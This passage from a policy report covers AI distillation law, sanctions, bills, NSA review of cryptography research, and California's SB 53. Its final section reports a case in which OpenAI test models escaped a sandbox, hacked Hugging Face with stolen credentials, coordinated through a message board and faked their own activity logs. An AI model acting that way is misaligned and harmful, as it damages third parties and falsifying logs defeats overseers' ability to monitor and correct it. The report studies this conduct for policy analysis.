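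A rule against all distillation would therefore prohibit a lot of ordinary research. A narrower rule against fraudulent access would be easier to defend and would cover most of what Anthropic described.

### Why existing law fits badly

The labs' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, so an American lab could sue for breach of contract. It would first have to show who was behind the accounts, and the party that accepted the terms may have been a proxy service. Even if the lab won, it would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States.

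Copyright offers little help against distillation because it protects a model's software code, which distillation does not copy. US law does not recognise an AI system as an author, so text that a model writes is protected only if a person contributed enough to it. Sokhansanj warns against changing this rule, because labs would then control later uses of text they did not write.

Trade-secret law worked against Linwei Ding because he copied files that Google had kept confidential. A lab sells its model's answers to anyone with an account, so those answers are hard to call secret. The labs' best argument is that millions of coordinated questions reveal much more than any ordinary customer could learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court accepted that mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to taking a trade secret. But the quotes came from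 a proprietary database, and the case also involved copied software code.

Labs might have a stronger claim over reasoning traces, because they hide or summarise them. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Sokhansanj found no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden traces, and a lab would have a much weaker claim if the attempt failed.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits the conduct better. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. That probably rules out a case based only on the terms of service. But a federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' login details to get past a state website's controls. A company that returns under false names after a lab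 has banned it is in a similar position. Prosecutors could bring charges, but they would have little chance of arresting employees in China.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

The government can punish foreign companies without taking them to court. To put a company on the Entity List, Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the public evidence appears to meet this standard for all three companies. Commerce added Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

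A listing would make it harder for the companies to buy American chips and software. It would do little to stop them from distilling Claude, which they already reached through intermediaries despite a ban. Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Washington has a rule that extends listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, but it suspended the rule until November 2026 under a trade truce with China.

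The president could go further by using emergency economic powers to freeze a company's assets, bar Americans from dealing with it and penalise the proxy services. Just Security recommends adding such measures in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them, to give the companies a reason to change their behaviour. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry would find hard to replace.

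Sanctions would also affect American companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Sanctions cannot recall weights already published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is free to download, so other developers can keep using and modifying it whatever happens to the company.

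### The White House memo and three bills

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memo signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised in the memo to share intelligence with American labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

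The memo accepts legitimate distillation as vital to making open models. It also concedes that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day, and by September the government's cybersecurity agency had issued recommendations for detecting distillation. Penalties have been slower, and in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to put the Chinese labs on the Entity List.

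Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and the networks that supply them with accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, decide whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and could impose sanctions.

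The bill broadly defines an attack as extracting a closed American model's capabilities to train another model by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. Because breaking the terms is enough on its own, a company's terms could determine whether somebody faces US sanctions. As introduced, the bill also applies to foreign attackers in any country. A French university that broke a lab's terms could technically count as an attacker, although the government would not have to impose sanctions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports action on distillation, wants changes to protect legitimate research.

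The original text requires a decision on the Entity List only for attacks that take place after the government finishes its first assessment. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February would not trigger that decision, though the president could still impose sanctions for them. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to bring penalties on "very few" additional people and companies, and the programme to cost $35 million to run through 2031.

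The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. It is not one of the three chip bills due to be attached to the defence act, though the act's final text could still include it.

A second bill deals with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillers, but in April Bloomberg reported that legal uncertainty was restricting what they shared. Sharing matters because a proxy network that one lab bans can carry on at another. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that work together in good faith solely to deal with an AI security risk. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July, the same day as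 a House version, and IFP was still urging Congress to pass it in August.

The protection would be an affirmative defence, according to Senator Schiff's office's summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A company would have to raise it after being sued, probably after an expensive exchange of documents. IFP recommends also requiring courts to promptly dismiss cases the law covers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reassure companies without waiting for Congress, as they did in 2014 for sharing cybersecurity information.

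This kind of exemption could affect the leading labs' own pace. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, contained a similar exemption that would also have protected companies coordinating delays to reduce security risks. A lab that fears losing ground by delaying might find it easier to delay if its competitors agreed to do the same.

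Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It would create no penalties. The agency would have to start within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The bill went to the House Science Committee for review.

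Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again in the new Congress.

### Account bans and the trade in logged conversations

For now, efforts to stop distillation come mostly from the labs themselves. They look for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, check customers' identities more carefully and block suspicious requests. Anthropic also has its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing all of it, which makes the answers less useful for training other models.

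Stricter detection creates problems for honest customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers. A lab therefore cannot simply ban every flagged account. It has to look for further evidence, such as shared payment details, while the distillers continue to collect answers.

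Distillers can also avoid the labs' checks by buying logs of other people's conversations. A business that runs an app on an American model may hold millions of its users' questions and the model's answers. If it sells them, the lab sees only ordinary use by a legitimate customer and has no fraudulent account to ban. Such logs are probably less useful than answers to carefully designed prompts, since the buyer cannot choose the questions, but they could provide plenty of examples of popular tasks such as coding.

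Labs could forbid resale in their contracts and audit their largest customers. They would then have to monitor what thousands of businesses do with stored text, which is much harder than monitoring traffic on their own servers.

### Enforcing limits on distillation

Distillation is easier to detect than the spread of ideas through researchers, because the lab receives every prompt sent to it directly. The lab also has a strong commercial reason to look for abuse, unlike a data centre that earns money by renting chips to a banned customer. But the lab cannot see who receives the answers or what they do with them.

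Only a few companies own frontier models, but they must watch many thousands of accounts, as well as cloud platforms and resellers. A distiller can move to a new account within hours, or to another lab's model. Bans can interrupt a campaign, but the distiller keeps the answers it has collected, and sanctions usually come after it has trained its model. Better detection and information sharing could make distillation slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop it.

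Limits on distillation may slightly speed up the leading labs' own research, because cheap imitations take some of the revenue that funds it.

A follower can distil only a model it can access, so a lab can prevent copying by keeping its best model internal. Fear of distillation gives labs another reason to delay releases, which would make it harder for outside researchers to test the most capable models.

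## Government review before publication: the NSA and the cryptographers

Followers can also learn new methods from the many results that AI researchers still publish. A government could try to slow this by reviewing papers before publication and holding back those that would help a rival most. The closest precedent is in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. From the mid-1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, tried to restrain academic research in the field. It ended up with a voluntary review scheme that lasted about a decade.

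### The discovery the NSA wanted to contain

Until the 1970s, governments had cryptography almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Both start from the same public numbers, say 23 and 5. One person picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other picks 15 and by the same steps sends 19. The first person then raises 19 to the power of 6, the second raises 8 to the power of 15, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but not 6 or 15. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the secret numbers on an ordinary computer when the numbers used are hundreds of digits long.

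The method takes a few lines to describe, and its inventors had used no secret material. The NSA still regarded it as classified, according to a now-declassified internal history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). The agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already had. It also wanted to protect American codes, some of which ran on equipment designed soon after the Second World War.

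### Threats and secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with papers on cryptography. He warned that the institute and the papers' authors might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

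Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and the agency would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Two of Hellman's students let him present their work at the symposium that October, because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. The government took no action.

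The NSA acted against two patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. That month, four inventors led by Carl Nicolai applied to patent a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Time reported that the scrambler cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the NSA had offered its inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they refused. In April 1978 the Patent Office ordered the inventors of both devices to keep them secret. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he told anyone outside the federal government how his device worked. Nicolai's group could not tell from its order who had asked for secrecy or why, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

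Both orders were lifted within months, after protests and press coverage. Middle managers at the NSA had requested the one on Davida's device, and a more senior committee then found that the material was already in print. The agency's experts also disagreed about whether Nicolai's scrambler was dangerous, even though they were judging a single finished invention in their own field. According to the NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research and communications security directorates opposed secrecy, partly because many unclassified systems already used the same technique, while the operations directorate wanted it. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security".

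### How the voluntary review worked

When Inman asked an NSA panel what to do about academic cryptography, it gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. He sought a law first, but the bill was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA history, because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes its work. The group considered making review compulsory, but rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary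 procedure instead:

1. The NSA announces which research areas it wants to see, after consulting the relevant scientific societies.
2. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any cuts, changes or delays it wants.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
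5. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, so at most two papers changed on security grounds. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough would get out, because submission was voluntary and journal referees saw each manuscript at the same time as the NSA.

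The NSA also tried to identify sensitive work before it began. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography. In 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would harm national security, and he offered NSA funding for it. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF eventually funded the research on condition that Adleman let it review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication.

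Even with this early access, the NSA missed the most important result. It had approved an earlier grant to Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption system that later protected much of the internet's traffic. According to the NSA history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". He and his colleagues then offered a report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

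### Why the scheme faded

Inman recalled that the scheme "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Banks, software companies and eventually ordinary internet users needed it, and the field had grown beyond the small group of academics who had agreed to cooperate.

The NSA had more success weakening encryption products than restricting research papers. It persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the government's Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses widely used, from 64 bits to 56, leaving an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try. Export controls also weakened encryption. From 1992, software companies could get quick permission to sell approved encryption abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, explain that companies earned more than half their revenue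 abroad and did not want to make two versions, so Americans got the weaker product too. The government largely gave up these controls in 2000. Diffie and Landau judge that the export policy had worked for 40 of its 50 years.

Open publication apparently did less harm than the NSA had feared. Inman later said that other countries adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected. He also said he would now care more about getting strong encryption to American companies quickly, after foreign spies stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design. Much of the evidence on foreign communications remains secret, so outsiders cannot check his assessment. But he had reason to defend his old position, so his change of mind is more credible.

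### What American law allows

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government its strongest power over a single invention. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the invention kept secret. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no court had ever reviewed whether a particular order was justified or tested the Act against the First Amendment's protection of free speech. At the end of the 2020 fiscal year, 5,915 orders were in force. But the Act applies only to people who seek a patent. Inman said that no question of secrecy would have arisen if Davida had published in a journal instead. An AI lab can avoid the Act by publishing a method without patenting it, or by keeping the method to itself.

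The Atomic Energy Act goes further and covers "restricted data", which includes all information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to official secrets. Inman wanted comparable authority over cryptography. The House committee found no evidence that private ideas in that field were "born classified", so he would have needed a new law to get that authority.

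A court tested the rule on restricted data in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. American courts almost never allow prior restraint, a government order that stops publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case decided that publishing the hydrogen bomb article met that standard and barred it. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with much the same information. The government dropped the case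 before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine printed the article.

I doubt the *Progressive* injunction would help a government that wanted to stop a paper on AI training. Morland's article concerned one weapon, and the judge could picture the damage. A more efficient training method has thousands of harmless uses, and any disaster would depend on many later decisions by other people. The government would have a better case against a paper containing working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen.

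Export law has a similar gap. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had used export limits on sharing technical data with foreigners to restrict what academics presented at open scientific meetings. Today's Export Administration Regulations exempt published information. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that is ordinarily shared widely and that the researchers are free to publish. A presidential directive of September 1985 also aimed to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* lists it among the main policies on information controls. Under these exemptions, if a training method were on the control list, a lab might need a licence to teach it privately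 to a foreign engineer but not to publish it.

The government could narrow the exemptions, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography. Lawyers at the NSA and the Pentagon disagreed. More than two years later, the study group on cryptography was negotiating over this issue, but nobody had given it a copy of the advice.

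Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, took the question to court in the 1990s. He wanted to publish the program's source code online without an export licence. The government claimed the power to stop him from distributing the code electronically, but not from printing it on paper. He won in the trial court and again on appeal, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and asked the court to declare the dispute moot. The decision is therefore not binding, though it suggests how other judges might rule.

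A government has more freedom to restrict publication when researchers have agreed to review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writings before publication. Officials could put a similar clause in AI contracts, or make review a condition of access to government computers and classified data, as the NSF did with Adleman's grant. But these terms would bind only researchers who want something from the government, and the largest labs can pay for most of their own research.

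### What secrecy costs

The best evidence on the drawbacks of secrecy orders comes from the economist Daniel Gross, who studied orders on more than 11,000 American patent applications during the Second World War. The Patent Office lifted most of them at once when the war ended, so Gross could track the inventions afterwards. He found that companies shifted their patenting away from the technical fields where they had received orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back the commercial use of the inventions and the later work that built on them, though they did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

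Some of these companies may have kept inventing but stopped patenting, so invention probably fell less than patenting did. AI researchers also work under very different conditions from wartime manufacturers, and their methods can spread in days. The finding on later work is probably the most relevant to AI, because researchers cannot build on results they cannot read about. For most technologies this is purely harmful, but a government that wants to slow AI research might count part of it as a benefit, although it would also lose useful applications and safety research.

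Inventors seldom recover their losses. The Invention Secrecy Act provides for compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders. Defence agencies argued that an invention meant only for the government had no market value if the government did not use it. An academic whose paper the government delays would find it even harder to put a monetary value on the loss, which might be a job or credit for a discovery.

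### Who would review AI research?

Wallerstein said cryptography was unusually easy to review because the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Also, very few papers would harm the NSA's work, and the agency, which used cryptography every day, could tell which ones.

AI has none of these advantages. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If one expert spent two days on each, reviewing them all would take about 180 people working full time for a year. The reviewers would have to understand frontier training, and the labs would try to hire them. If AI systems start to write large numbers of papers, officials will need either many more reviewers or AI systems to do the reviewing.

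Candidates for the job would include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government, and the NSA, which has experience with secrets. But neither trains frontier models, so both would probably need advice from the companies that do. Those companies would then see their competitors' ideas before anybody else, and could gain by recommending delay.

### How would a reviewer recognise a dangerous advance?

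"Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper on machine translation, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper reported better translations and shorter training times, and a national security reviewer would have had little reason to stop it. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the small tests in a typical paper can make such an important idea look modest. Many other results look promising in small tests but disappear at larger scale.

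An official rule could set a numerical threshold, such as requiring review of any method that halves the compute needed to reach a given capability. This would be clearer than a judgement about national security, but authors could avoid review by testing their method at a scale where the gain is small. The rule would also miss small gains that compound. Eight independent efficiency improvements of 10% each would together more than double efficiency (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), although none comes near the threshold.

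A list of sensitive topics would be easier to apply. Officials might ask to see papers on automated AI research, large-scale reinforcement learning or new ways to generate training data. But publishing such a list would show rivals where American officials expect the next breakthroughs. The NSA had the same problem when Hellman asked it what to avoid.

The choice is even harder for safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human preferences, partly because they wanted systems to do what people intend. The method later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Blocking the paper would have delayed both an advance in capability and a basic tool for making models safer.

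### Labs already withhold their best results

Compulsory review would make little difference at the leading labs, because they already decide for themselves what to keep secret. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The following year it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing both competition and safety.

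Other labs have similar policies. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder to get approval to publish. These limits are stricter than the NSA's scheme, which let authors ignore the agency's advice. But a lab can drop them whenever publishing would help it recruit researchers or impress investors.

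A practical review scheme could cover the few companies that train frontier models, but those companies publish little that would help a rival. The researchers who publish freely are mainly at universities, smaller companies and Chinese labs. A scheme that covered them would have to deal with tens of thousands of authors, many of them abroad. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and an account of how it had trained the model, and American officials could not have stopped it. China's proposed export limits on AI technology may make its labs less open, but the Chinese government will decide whether to impose them.

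Other people can also make the same discovery independently. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, secretly worked out the methods now known as RSA and Diffie–Hellman in 1973 and 1974. Academics in America found and published the same ideas within four years, and GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. Secrecy delayed public knowledge of the methods by only a few years, in a field with very few outside researchers. In AI, where many well-funded teams work on the same problems, the delay would probably be much shorter.

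If review did hold papers back, some followers with little money would fall further behind, because they depend most on published methods. A leading lab would still have its own discoveries but would lose some of the ideas it now gets free from universities, which could slow it a little. Under an American scheme, both could still use foreign papers.

### Proposals for stronger controls

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than humans could kill everyone, published the strongest recent proposal, a draft international agreement to halt progress towards such AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit large training runs. It would also go beyond reviewing papers and prohibit research that brings such systems closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. An international ban would prevent papers blocked in one country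 from being published in another.

Restrictions would be much harder to enforce on research than on chips, because a small team can secretly develop a new algorithm on ordinary computers. The draft therefore relies on legal bans and several kinds of verification, which would probably require close surveillance of people with the relevant skills. The restrictions would also have to overcome the constitutional objections in the United States. Supporters can reply that the danger justifies exceptional powers, as it did for nuclear weapons. That argument depends on persuading governments that the danger is comparable, and on defining forbidden research narrowly enough to exclude most of computer science.

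Most policy work favors disclosure instead. None of IFP's 23 recommendations on automated AI research calls for review before publication, and several would have companies reveal more about their work. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulatory body that is likely to be misused, and an office with the power to stop scientific papers would clearly carry that risk. But a detailed report on how a lab automates its research could help competitors do the same. A lab could give officials the details in confidence and publish only a summary, which would inform the government without giving it control over what scientists publish.

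## Reporting on AI use inside labs: California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

Officials who want to know how fast a lab is automating its research depend mostly on what the lab tells them. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law to make large AI developers report on the risks of their internal use. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

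### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

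| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
| Alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours |
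| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days |
| Send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |

Each large developer writes its own framework and sets its own risk thresholds. The framework must explain how the company assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews those assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

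*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that under this approach companies design the precautions and disclose their evidence because they have most of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 Cal OES must publish anonymised information about incidents every year.

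The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement or does not report an incident. Nobody else can sue over these failures, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A single fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as "large". The law firm O'Melveny describes the penalties as applying to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident may face no fine.

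In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can at least compare a released model with the company's published framework, which they can't do with a model they have never heard of.

### How the breach happened

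OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a way out and reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

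The attack ended on 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test a few days later and announced this on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could write to each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

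The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their findings therefore contain much more information about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

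At a hearing in the state Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
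3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories.

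The fourth is less clear. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, though KQED reports that the exclusion applies to this kind of evaluation. The faked logs look like the deception the law describes, but the state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not define "materially". Cal OES's reading is defensible, but a stricter regulator could have argued the opposite.

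Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A flood of trivial reports would be unhelpful, but officials could probably handle a much broader definition of a reportable incident. If five labs each reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would receive fewer than two per working day.

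A duty to report would not have informed the public of this attack much sooner, because OpenAI announced its role eight days after the attack ended. It would matter more when a lab's agents break into a system and the victim doesn't notice, because the lab then has much less reason to come forward.

The breach may still have appeared in one of OpenAI's confidential summaries to Cal OES, though it is unclear whether running a model in a test counts as "internal use". California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

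### How far the EU's rules reach

The EU's rules fit this kind of incident better. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also finds a good case that the AI Act itself covers many unreleased models, because the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, adds that a general-purpose model built into such a system should count as being on the market.

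The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI systems that speed up the development of commercial models, because that work is aimed at a product. No court has tested this reading. The "own use" provision concerns use in the EU, so a lab that runs an unreleased model only in California could argue that the provision does not apply.

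OpenAI notified the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules, about the breach. This does not show that the Act required notification, since a company may report voluntarily to stay on good terms with a regulator.

European officials also learn less about internal models than about released ones. When a developer puts a model on the market, it must submit a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results. If the model stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the developer's safety procedures, plus any incident reports.

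### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, and found three gaps that recur in different forms.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so it is often unclear when internal use becomes subject to their rules. Suppose a lab gives an unreleased model to 20 researchers in March, to 500 in April, and to automated agents that run day and night in May. The law does not make clear in which month the lab should have reviewed its risk assessment. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a bigger gap. It would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company, so the prohibition would not cover a model used only internally.

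Most rules are written as if a model stays much the same after the developer has assessed it. Inside a lab, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools and combine it with other models. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a lab assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the lab considered each change too small to matter, it need not disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in the model instead of the calendar, but the developer still decides which changes are important enough to require it.

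**Information that only the lab holds.** OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents in tests more than 80 times, according to the state's complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of these cases are confirmed cyberattacks. The state had subpoenaed the company in October. Fifteen states also jointly demanded information about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They knew to ask because the breach was already public.

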